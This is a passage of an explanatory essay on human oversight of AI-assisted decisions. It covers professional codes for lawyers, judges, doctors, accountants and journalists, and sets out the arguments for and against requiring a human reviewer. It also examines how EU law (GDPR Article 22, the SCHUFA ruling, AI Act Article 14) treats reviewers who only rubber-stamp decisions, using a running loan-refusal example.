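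She has to look up all fifteen cases in the draft. An invented case is the easiest error to find because a search returns nothing. It takes longer to discover that a higher court has overruled a real case, or that the case doesn't support the sentence citing it, perhaps because the quotation comes from a dissenting judge. She must also compare the facts in the draft with the evidence. If the draft puts the refusal in March and the letter is dated May, a deadline may depend on the difference.

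The hardest error to catch is an omission. Lawyers must tell the court about controlling decisions that go directly against their client if the other side hasn't cited them. Checking the citations already there won't reveal a missing one, so a lawyer has to do enough research of her own to know the relevant law. She also needs that knowledge to judge whether the arguments are sound and whether they are the ones her client should be making.

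The lawyer has the same duties when she uses a specialised legal tool. Opinion 512 treats court filings separately from the general duty of competence. Before she submits the brief, she must review the output, including its analysis and citations, correct misstatements and misleading arguments, and add missing authority. She may ask a junior lawyer or a paralegal to pull the cases, but she must supervise that work and remains responsible for what she files. *What Washington Attorneys Need to Know Now* (Washington State Bar News, 2026) describes a case in which an Alabama federal judge disqualified three experienced lawyers over invented citations, although their firm had a written ban on unverified AI. The judge held that high status in a firm increases the duty to verify.

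Opinion 512 also lets a lawyer who bills by the hour charge for the time she spends instructing the tool and reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. A lawyer on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not she reads the fifteen cases, so she gets no extra pay for checking them.

### Judges

The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI for everyone who holds judicial office in December 2023, and most of its substance hasn't changed since. Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, and they must check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before they use or rely on it. The guidance doesn't recommend AI for legal analysis, or for research that turns up new material a judge can't verify independently. Clerks and judicial assistants may use AI tools, but the judge should discuss this with them and make sure they deal with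 the risks.

Judges generally don't have to describe the research behind a judgment, so the parties may never learn that AI played a part. They can read the published reasons and appeal, which is more than the loan applicant could do with a score, but they see the text only once it has taken effect. Washington State Bar News mentions that the US federal judge Julien Neals withdrew one of his own decisions. Lawyers had noticed quotations in it that didn't exist in the cases cited. Lawyers catch careless work by other lawyers in the same way, but here the check should have come before the decision was issued.

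### Computing, journalism and accountancy

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics, revised in 2018, asks members to evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly and to take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently while the system is in use, or they shouldn't deploy it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) code requires members to put public safety first and to accept only tasks they are qualified for, unless they have disclosed their limitations. The institute's standard IEEE 7000 adds a process for identifying ethical concerns during design.

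None of these texts requires a person to approve each output. They address errors that someone reviewing a single file can't see, such as a pattern of loan refusals in one district. Their discipline is also weaker, because the ACM can expel a member who violates its code but can't stop her from writing loan software, which requires no licence.

Journalists in most democracies aren't licensed. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and its partners published in November 2023, therefore places most duties on media outlets. They must keep human decisions central to long-term strategy and daily editorial choices, have AI systems independently evaluated before use, and answer for everything they publish. They should also assign AI-related responsibilities to particular people. The charter doesn't say whether an editor has to read each AI-written football report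 before it appears, and it has no disciplinary body to settle the matter.

The accountants' rules resemble the ABA's. In 2023, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants revised its code, which many national bodies adopt and enforce, to address new technology. Before using a technology's output, an accountant must determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose. She must consider how heavily she will rely on it, whether anyone has tested the tool for that purpose, and what experience she or her firm has with it. She must also consider whether she understands the tool well enough to explain it, or has access to an expert who does. She can draw on the expert's technical knowledge, but she must still judge for herself whether the output is fit to use.

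### Every output, or as much as the risk warrants

| | What people must check | Who checks | How closely | What they may delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, worldwide | AI outputs that will shape clinical care | A licensed physician | Every output | Consultation, but not the final decision |
| Doctors, United States | Clinical decisions that AI influences; AI-written records | A physician who could do the task without AI | In proportion to risk, but every record | Not the final review of records |
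| Lawyers, ABA | AI output in legal work | The lawyer | Depends on tool and task, but everything filed in court | Checking, under supervision |
| Lawyers, California proposal | Any output used for a client | The lawyer | Every output | Not stated in the comment on competence |
| Judges, England and Wales | Information from AI tools | The judge | Before every use | Research by staff, but not responsibility |
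| Computing | The system and its risks | Those who build and run it | More often if risks are hard to predict | Not stated |
| Journalism | AI systems before use; published content | The outlet and outside evaluators | Not stated for single items | Tasks the outlet assigns to its people |
| Accountancy | Whether an output suits its purpose | The accountant | Depends on reliance, testing and experience | Technical understanding, to an expert |

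The ABA and the Californian committee ask for nearly the same work on a brief, but they differ on material that never reaches a court. Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who has AI summarise many long contracts. She doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has first checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. California's proposed comment has no such allowance, and would seem to require her to verify every summary she uses.

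Suppose the lawyer has 300 contracts and each takes half an hour to read. Reading them all would take 150 hours, and reading a sample of 30 would take 15. Even if she finds no errors in the sample, the tool could still be getting almost one contract in ten wrong, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so about 25 of the remaining 270 summaries could be faulty. That may be acceptable if she wants a rough idea of how many contracts a client will have to renegotiate, but not if a single missed clause could stop the sale of a company.

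Past experience with a tool is weaker evidence than a deliberate test. A lawyer who has used a program for a year remembers only the mistakes she noticed, and she will have noticed few if she rarely checked its output. The supplier may also have since replaced the underlying model. The ABA's sentence on "less independent verification" is therefore most defensible for its own example, generating ideas, where a bad suggestion wastes a minute, and least defensible for legal research.

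In medicine, *Balancing Innovation and Control* argues that the level of oversight should depend on the potential harm to patients, because human review of every AI output is not always practical or necessary. AI agents strengthen this argument. California's state bar has replaced its 2023 guidance with new guidance that covers them, as Wilson Elser (2026) explains. An agent that assembles a case file may run two hundred searches and discard most of what it finds. A duty to verify "any output" used for the client covers the finished file, but it is less clear whether it covers the discarded documents, even though one of them might have won the case.

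Still, a full-verification rule is easy to understand and hard to evade. A lawyer who didn't read a case can't excuse herself by saying that her tool had been reliable so far. With a scaled rule, she first has to estimate the risk, often when she is short of time and would prefer it to be low.

### The dispute over the "clinician in the loop"

Some doctors object that they are poorly placed to carry out review duties like the WMA's. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what she takes to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may undergo unnecessary and potentially harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the delay will harm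 the patient and the doctor may be liable.

A clinician may have full authority to disagree with an AI system, as the codes ask, but find it harder to disagree than to give way. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. It depends on clinicians who already work at the limits of their time and attention being able to look after patients and also reliably detect errors in complex systems.

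Clinicians can't prevent or catch some of those errors however hard they try. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that an endoscopist can't inspect a system's training data, change an update, or detect alone that the system's accuracy is drifting. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) separates what a national regulator can do, what a hospital must do for its own setting, and what remains for the individual clinician. He considers that remainder a heavy burden for which physicians are poorly prepared, and thinks the idea that physicians bear final responsibility poorly reflects modern practice. Much of the support for his criticism comes from experiments that bear on how well physicians detect errors.

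Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues criticise human-in-the-loop oversight more harshly in a *Lancet* viewpoint, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises in *Who's really in the loop?* They call such oversight more a symbolic reassurance than a protection, and argue that a single reviewer misses harms to particular groups of patients. They want to move responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and to give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems.

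In August 2026, the AMA restated the opposing view in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*. It argues that individual tasks will change, but patients will continue to rely on physicians for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. On the thyroid ward, that means a physician who knows that the patient's mother died of cancer and that he would rather have a biopsy than spend a year worrying. If her decision goes wrong, he can ask her why she made it, and she, unlike software, can owe him an explanation or an apology.

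Patients seem to want human oversight. In an international survey by the World Endoscopy Organization, which *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. The endoscopists worried about liability, extra procedures and dependence on AI. The survey is good evidence of what patients expect, but it doesn't show whether endoscopists catch the system's mistakes. Patients who expect them to may be relying on protection they don't have.

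*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* reports British interviews in which most participants thought that clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility for patient outcomes. But one doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

Toro-Tobon's group objects to making the doctor the final guarantor of a product, while the AMA defends the doctor's role as the person who makes and explains a decision about a patient. These positions are compatible if the work is divided. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* would have developers validate their updates and document limitations, hospitals test and monitor the systems locally, and clinicians interpret the output for each patient. Duke University's health system reports a similar emphasis in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond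 human in the loop*, a note on a commentary in which a clinician's oversight depends on knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene.

The WMA's statement contains both positions without reconciling them. Final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy "must always lie with the physician", yet liability should be shared in proportion to each party's role "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone". These sentences are compatible if the first is about the clinical decision and the second is about the failure of a tool. The endocrinologist would then be responsible for how she examined the nodule, weighed the warning and advised her patient, while the developer and the hospital would be responsible for a tool that mistakes harmless cysts for cancer too often.

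## The reasons given for requiring a human

The endocrinologist who doubts an AI tool's warning may be involved in the decision because she can catch the tool's mistakes, because she knows what her patient wants, or because the patient can hold her to account afterwards. Codes often use a single phrase like "human oversight" for all such reasons. This makes it hard to tell whether a reviewer has fulfilled the code's purpose, since she may do one of these jobs well and another badly.

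Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that lawmakers rarely state what they want the human to do. For example, a draft of the EU's AI Act required oversight to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the three law professors had to infer that the human was meant both to correct errors and to protect dignity. They list nine roles that a person involved in a particular decision might play, which the table applies to the lender. They specify what the person needs for only some of these roles, so the other entries in the last column are inferred from the example.

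| Role | What the employee does at the lender | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes factual errors, biased results, and scores that don't fit the applicant's situation | Evidence, skill and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down | Practice in assessing loans without it |
| Justificatory | Explains the refusal | Insight into how the system reached it |
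| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person and hears her out | Time and attention |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Power, information, judgment and time |
| Stand-in | Shows that the lender has done something about the risks | Her presence |
| Friction | Slows the flow of decisions | A step that the software can't skip |
| Warm body | Keeps her job | Her presence |
| Interface | Enters the applicant's details and passes on the result | Clear language |

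Crootof and colleagues point out that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who explains a decision needs insight into it but no such power. Suppose the lender can choose between two employees. One was a credit analyst for ten years and would quickly notice that some of the debts in a file belong to another woman, but he has never spoken to an applicant. The other advises customers in a branch and explains refusals patiently, but she can't read a credit file well enough to challenge a score. The analyst suits the corrective role. The adviser would suit the justificatory role if someone taught her how the system works, but giving her the power to overturn scores would catch few errors.

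The human's stated role is sometimes not the real one. Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", because doctors value their jobs. Preserving jobs may be a good aim, but people who pursue it often say the human is there to catch errors. If errors were the only concern, a regulator could require a more accurate system without preserving the jobs.

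### Catching the system's mistakes

Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them didn't check, charged those who failed to answer, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No employee was involved at any stage. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The state settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

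The case shows why people want a reviewer, but also how little a reviewer may achieve. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and an office that wrongly accuses 44 of every 100 people is still failing badly.

This reason justifies employing a reviewer only if she removes more mistakes than she introduces, however conscientious she is. It may stop applying as systems improve. A lender could need a reviewer in the first year and find in the fifth that she only makes the decisions worse. Experiments on whether reviewers notice errors therefore matter more to this argument than to the others.

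Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. For example, a credit score may correctly predict repayment from every figure in the file and still leave out what a fair-minded lender would want to know.

### Judging the applicant on her own merits

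Suppose the applicant missed four payments in one year because she had stopped working to care for her dying father. She has since repaid everything. The file contains no factual error, but her missed payments lower her score as much as anyone else's would.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives a similar example of a student with poor marks. A teacher who talks to him may learn that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings, and can then extend a deadline or set a different kind of test. The paper calls this quality empathy and distinguishes it from holding everyone to the same standard.

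In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues on philosophical grounds that only human judgment can meaningfully serve "individual justice", the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to previous cases or generalisation from them. A scoring system trained on past borrowers can't assess an applicant this way, because it works by comparing the applicant with those borrowers. If the lender added a field for people who have cared for a relative, the system would just compare the applicant with a smaller group of past borrowers.

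One objection is that people generalise too. A loan officer who trusts the applicant to repay probably does so because other carers recovered once they went back to work. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, adds that governments already require seat belts and vaccinations based on population-wide evidence, and sees no obvious reason to reject such evidence in a prediction about one person.

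Huq concedes a narrower point, with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would probably have been different if the screen had been red. Huq thinks this difference matters when an authority assigns responsibility for something in the past, because a penalty based on statistics alone doesn't deter anyone, but that it matters less for predictions. By this reasoning, the lender may refuse the applicant because people like her often default, but it may not accuse her of lying about her income because people like her often lie.

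In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera argues that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe a right to be treated as an individual, even if they are fair and accurate. Her argument doesn't apply directly to lending, because a loan refusal isn't a punishment.

Judging each case individually also means that similar people may be treated differently. Another applicant with the same history may get a reviewer who has never cared for anyone and sees only four missed payments. Green describes a lasting dilemma for officials such as judges and social workers, who are supposed to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. Doing more of one means doing less of the other, and no formula gives the right balance. Huq reports that sentences for similar crimes in American federal courts began to vary much more from judge to judge after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines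 advisory in 2005.

A reviewer who follows a system's recommendation to refuse a loan may still have given individual judgment. If she reads the applicant's explanation, considers it and concludes that the loan is still too large, she has judged the case and happens to agree with the system. If she would have signed whatever the system recommended, she hasn't judged the case, even if the refusal is correct. The difference is whether another explanation could have changed her decision, and nobody can tell that from one signed refusal.

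The reviewer also needs permission to use what she learns. Huq observes that where a rule fixes in advance which facts count, new facts don't change the outcome. If the manager forbids approvals below the cut-off, a reviewer who sympathises with the applicant still can't approve her application.

### Respect for the person

Some people object to an automated refusal, even if it is accurate and takes everything relevant into account, because they think it treats a person as an object. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument. In the strong version, human involvement alone makes the decision more respectful. In the weaker version, the human has to do something for the affected person, such as consider her circumstances or let her contest the result.

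In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Susienka argues that a machine's decision can wrong someone even if human experts agree with it. In her view, a person who is sentenced to life in prison or denied life-saving treatment by an insurer deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates what it means for their life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks that people who hand such decisions to machines also harm themselves, because they lose the capacity to take responsibility for their society.

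Others base the requirement on the relationship between judge and judged. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that anyone who judges others should be subject to the same laws. A judge who sends someone to prison knows that she could go to prison herself. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley argues that dignity includes protection from dehumanisation, and that courts should interpret the European right to a fair trial accordingly.

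Huq considers "dignity" too vague to settle the matter without a fuller theory, and notes that a survey of US Supreme Court opinions found the justices using the word in five senses. He also doubts that people feel more respected when a human decides. Someone who claims welfare may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. An impersonal system would spare her that. Our applicant might likewise prefer being scored by software to telling a loan officer how her father died. She may instead want mercy, but Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, by definition.

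His point about welfare offices is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human contact is pleasant, but it doesn't refute Susienka, who is arguing about what one person owes another, however the encounter feels. Her standard is very demanding. An employee who signs four hundred recommendations a day can't appreciate what each means for someone's life, so her signature wouldn't meet it. Susienka also limits her claim to high-stakes decisions, mainly those in which the decision-maker already owes the person a duty, as a doctor or judge does. She wants public debate to settle which decisions qualify, but a small personal loan probably wouldn't.

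For decisions such as whether to grant a loan, the weaker version of the argument seems enough. The applicant has a claim to accurate treatment, an honest reason and a chance to object. A lender could provide much of this without having an employee make the original decision, as long as someone who can reverse a refusal hears the objection.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

An applicant who knows the real reason a lender refused her can correct a mistake, change her finances or go elsewhere. But suppose the reviewer tells her that her debts are too high, because that sounds plausible, when her score was actually low because she had moved house three times. She spends a year paying off the debts, applies again and is refused again. Crootof and colleagues call an explanation like this little more than a rationalisation after the fact.

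Many defenders of human decisions believe that people can give real reasons and that complex AI systems can't. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, disputes the claim about people, even for honest and capable judges. Judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, and if they respond rationally to that uncertainty, their written opinions will often not match how they reached the result. For example, a judge might think a lender has a slightly stronger case than a borrower but rule for the borrower because a mistake against the borrower would do far more harm. Her opinion would set out the legal arguments for the borrower and might never mention that she found them weaker.

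Cox's argument removes a supposed advantage of people over machines, but reasons are still as valuable to the person who needs them. Loan officers also usually face simpler questions than judges do. An employee who can see which factors lowered a score can report them accurately even if she didn't help choose them.

Answering for a decision is different from explaining it. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a person can compensate a victim, and can be deterred by the prospect of having to, whereas an AI system has no legal personality and can't be liable. This supports making some person or organisation responsible, but not necessarily the employee who signs off on the decision. She may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure she couldn't prevent.

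Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system. It also matters whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A reviewer could have a perfect explanation and full formal responsibility, but this would not help an applicant whose decision letter gave no way to contact the reviewer.

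### Public trust

People may accept a decision more readily if they know a human took part. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. A lender that wants applicants' trust might therefore gain more by relying less on credit bureau data than by having a person sign off on its decisions.

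Trust and good results can also conflict. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at locating defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to dig. Their digs found defective pipes at a far lower rate, Huq notes, so more residents kept bad pipes.

The public's preference for humans may not last. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), which endorses Huq's position, suggests that the public may in time call for governments to let AI decide. That would weaken the argument from trust but not Susienka's. The argument from trust is also easy to abuse, because a reviewer who reads nothing can reassure applicants as well as a careful one, as long as the applicants don't find out.

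### Slowing decisions down

Software can repeat a mistake very quickly, and requiring a person to sign each decision slows it down. Suppose a faulty update at nine in the morning makes the lender's system recommend refusing everyone who is self-employed. If the system sends its own letters, it could refuse thousands of people by one o'clock. If an employee has to sign each decision, and signs fifty an hour, at most two hundred refusals will have been sent by then. Even if she never notices the fault, the lender has more time to discover it.

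A human may be required simply to slow a process down, which demands less of the reviewer than any of the other purposes. Crootof and colleagues give the example of requiring human approval for individual trades to slow high-frequency trading. Huq extends the idea to government power, arguing that an action that costs almost nothing is likely to become more common, and that keeping people involved in drone strikes could prevent a rapid increase in the number of strikes.

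But the delay from requiring a human hurts the people who are waiting. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes access to justice around the world as dire, and insisting on a human judge for every dispute could leave many people with no decision at all. A lender that only wants to limit the damage from a faulty update could cap the number of refusals its software may send in an hour, which costs less than an employee and works even when no employee is present.

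### A right to a human decision, or to a better one

Huq concludes that none of these reasons supports a general right to a human decision. He writes about governments, so applying his argument to a private lender extends it somewhat. He also thinks such a right only makes sense as a right to human judgment after the machine has classified someone, since people are always involved in designing the system.

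The hardest case for him comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious employee looked into the result. It seems obvious that everyone in her position should have access to such an employee.

Huq answers that people whom the system has correctly refused will appeal too. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors. A reviewer has no easy way to tell them from the Catherines, whom the system refused wrongly, and who appeals may depend more on wealth or education than on the merits of the case. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. All 50 appeal, along with 150 whom it refused correctly, and the reviewer judges 80% of each group correctly. She reverses 40 of the wrongful refusals, leaving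 10, but grants 30 loans that she shouldn't. The number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 40. If 300 correctly refused people appeal instead of 150, she grants 60 bad loans and the number of wrong decisions rises to 70.

He would rather spend the money on auditing the system and improving its data. Instead of a right to a human decision, he tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would require sound training data, performance up to industry standards, and respect for due process, privacy and equality.

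The arithmetic is sound, but it counts every error as equally bad. Losing a home may harm Catherine Taylor much more than an undeserved benefit harms everyone else. If so, appeals could be worthwhile even if they increased the total number of errors. An audit, which looks for patterns, also wouldn't have corrected her file. Huq points out that criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions, but they also let convicted people appeal.

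Cox has a different objection, which is that people who ask for a better decision assume they know what "better" means. In Susienka's example, the designers of a bank's lending system may choose to avoid risky borrowers even if that means turning away some safe ones. A system that does this well is better for the bank than for the safe borrowers it refuses. Choosing the objective in advance doesn't settle whether it is the right one. This is a strong argument for scrutinising whoever sets the cut-off for loans, but a weaker one for reviewing individual applications, because the reviewer usually has to accept the cut-off.

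Huq accepts that machines aren't suited to decisions with an ethical component, and says that many questions before the courts have one. This puts him closer to Binns than their conclusions suggest. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether a particular decision, such as whether to lend to a woman who missed payments while caring for her father, is only a prediction or also a judgment about what she deserves.

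Since Huq wrote, AI systems have also become able to read her letter about those payments and respond to it, so a system can consider information that doesn't fit into a field on a form before it refuses someone. This strengthens Huq's case against the complaint that machines couldn't take in an unexpected reason. Susienka would still want a person to take responsibility for the gravest decisions.

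### Life, freedom and force

Pope Leo XIV took a position close to hers when he told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that humans must continue to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). He also warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. In his view, many of the ethical principles are already known, and the world mainly lacks institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

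A month later, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority to give AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to let superintelligent AI make decisions for it, and believe humanity should do so in many cases. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about entrusting life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

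Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called the idea that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd", Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it carry out a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern society. Axios stood by its story.

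The dispute is mainly about humans in command, and only indirectly about the employee who signs a loan. But Amodei's distinction is harder to apply to lending than to driving. Assessing one application looks like a task, yet a system that assesses nearly every application in a country helps determine who can buy a home or start a business, even though each reviewer sees only one file at a time.

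## When human review becomes a formality

Most purposes of human review depend on the reviewer doing something, so an employee who signs loan refusals without opening the files serves few of them. A review rule therefore protects applicants less if a lender can satisfy it with such an employee.

### Three kinds of rule

Green found three approaches to human involvement in the 41 policies he surveyed. Twenty policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise that a person must keep discretion over the decision. Seven require the person's input to be "meaningful".

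All twenty policies on solely automated decisions are laws or bills, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best known. Those in Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, much as the GDPR does. Those in Bahrain, Brazil and Uganda allow them but give protections to the people affected. Twelve of the twenty policies explicitly grant the right to have a human reconsider the decision afterwards.

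Ten of the fourteen policies on discretion concern American software that predicts, for example, whether a defendant will be arrested again or whether the authorities will remove a child from home. The department that uses the child welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answered its critics by stressing that supervisors had "full discretion over call screening decisions". Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges would use their own discretion. Such rules allow people to disagree with the software, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they ever consider doing so.

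The seven policies on "meaningful" input acknowledge this problem. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, told organisations that oversight must be more than "just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner similarly warned that a decision doesn't escape the GDPR's restriction merely because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Green draws three conditions from these policies: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information herself. He complains that none of the seven sets a standard for judging whether a particular review meets these conditions.

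### Why a lender might add a nominal human

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applications a day under a law that restricts decisions only if they are solely automated. If its software sends the refusals, the lender needs a legal ground for automating them, has to explain the logic to applicants, and must employ people to reconsider the refusals that applicants contest. It could instead pay someone to click "confirm" on each refusal, which at ten seconds a click would take under three hours. On a literal reading of the law, the lender would then avoid the extra duties because a human took part in every decision.

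The applicant is worse off than she was without the employee, because she receives the same refusal and has lost her right to have somebody reconsider it. Green thinks that laws of this kind may encourage organisations to add superficial oversight to avoid having to reconsider decisions, as other legal scholars had warned before him.

He also objects that a ban on solely automated decisions changes nothing in courts and child welfare offices, where the public has protested most against algorithms, because a human usually makes the final decision there already. Where such a ban has exceptions, he argues, the right to ask for a human afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed. A family that has lost its benefits may not know about the right, or may wait months for an answer while the rent is due.

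### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

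The article doesn't define "solely", so the regulators' guidance matters. According to the Working Party, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's results without any actual influence on the outcome. On this reading, having an employee click through the results doesn't take the lender's decisions outside the article. But the guidance doesn't bind a court, and a regulator can apply it only after finding out what the employee actually does.

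The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided such a case in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software picked up signs of fraud. The company said that employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the evidence. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had also not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge.

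Uber lost on this point even though it could name a team and describe a procedure. A lender in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewer did with particular files, such as records of which documents she opened and examples of refusals she reversed, with her notes on why. Many lenders would have no such records because their software logs only the final click.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

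The dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, began with a loan much like the one in our example. A bank refused to lend to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, claiming trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

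If this argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her a full explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the bank that did count as one didn't know how the score was calculated. The German court that referred the case feared this gap in protection.

The Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' warning that any other reading would create a risk of "circumventing" Article 22. The judges also observed that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

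Under the ruling, a nominal human reviewer makes less difference. If our lender buys its scores from a bureau and refuses nearly everyone below the cut-off, the bureau has made an automated decision about the applicant before the lender's employee opens the file. Her signature doesn't change that, because the bureau's duties depend on how heavily the lender relies on the score.

The test has an advantage over watching reviewers because a court can apply it to a table of scores and outcomes. But it may cover some genuine reviews. Imagine two lenders that each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Nobody reads the files at the first, while at the second an experienced officer reads each file carefully and agrees with the score 98 times. The outcomes are identical, and the judges didn't set a percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. The second lender would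 have to prove how its officer works, as Uber had to.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped the proposal. The member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own.

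### The AI Act: what a reviewer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act approaches the reviewer from another direction. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. They must supply a system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

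- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine instead of checking the evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

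This is much more specific than "solely", but it mainly concerns what the overseer is able to do. A lender could buy a system with clear explanations and a large override button, train an employee about automation bias, and then give her 500 files a day. The developer would have done its part, but whether the lender had would depend on how much time "support" implies, and the Act gives no figure.

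The Act does require people to check each result from one kind of system, remote biometric identification, but it has no such rule for credit. Before a deployer acts on an identification, for example when a camera matches a face in a crowd to a wanted person, at least two competent people must separately verify it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

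Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux think Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires someone who can correct the process from outside. If they are right, the employee who signs the loans might satisfy the GDPR but not the AI Act.

In any case, the lender has time to comply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the amending regulation, published in the EU's EUR-Lex database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

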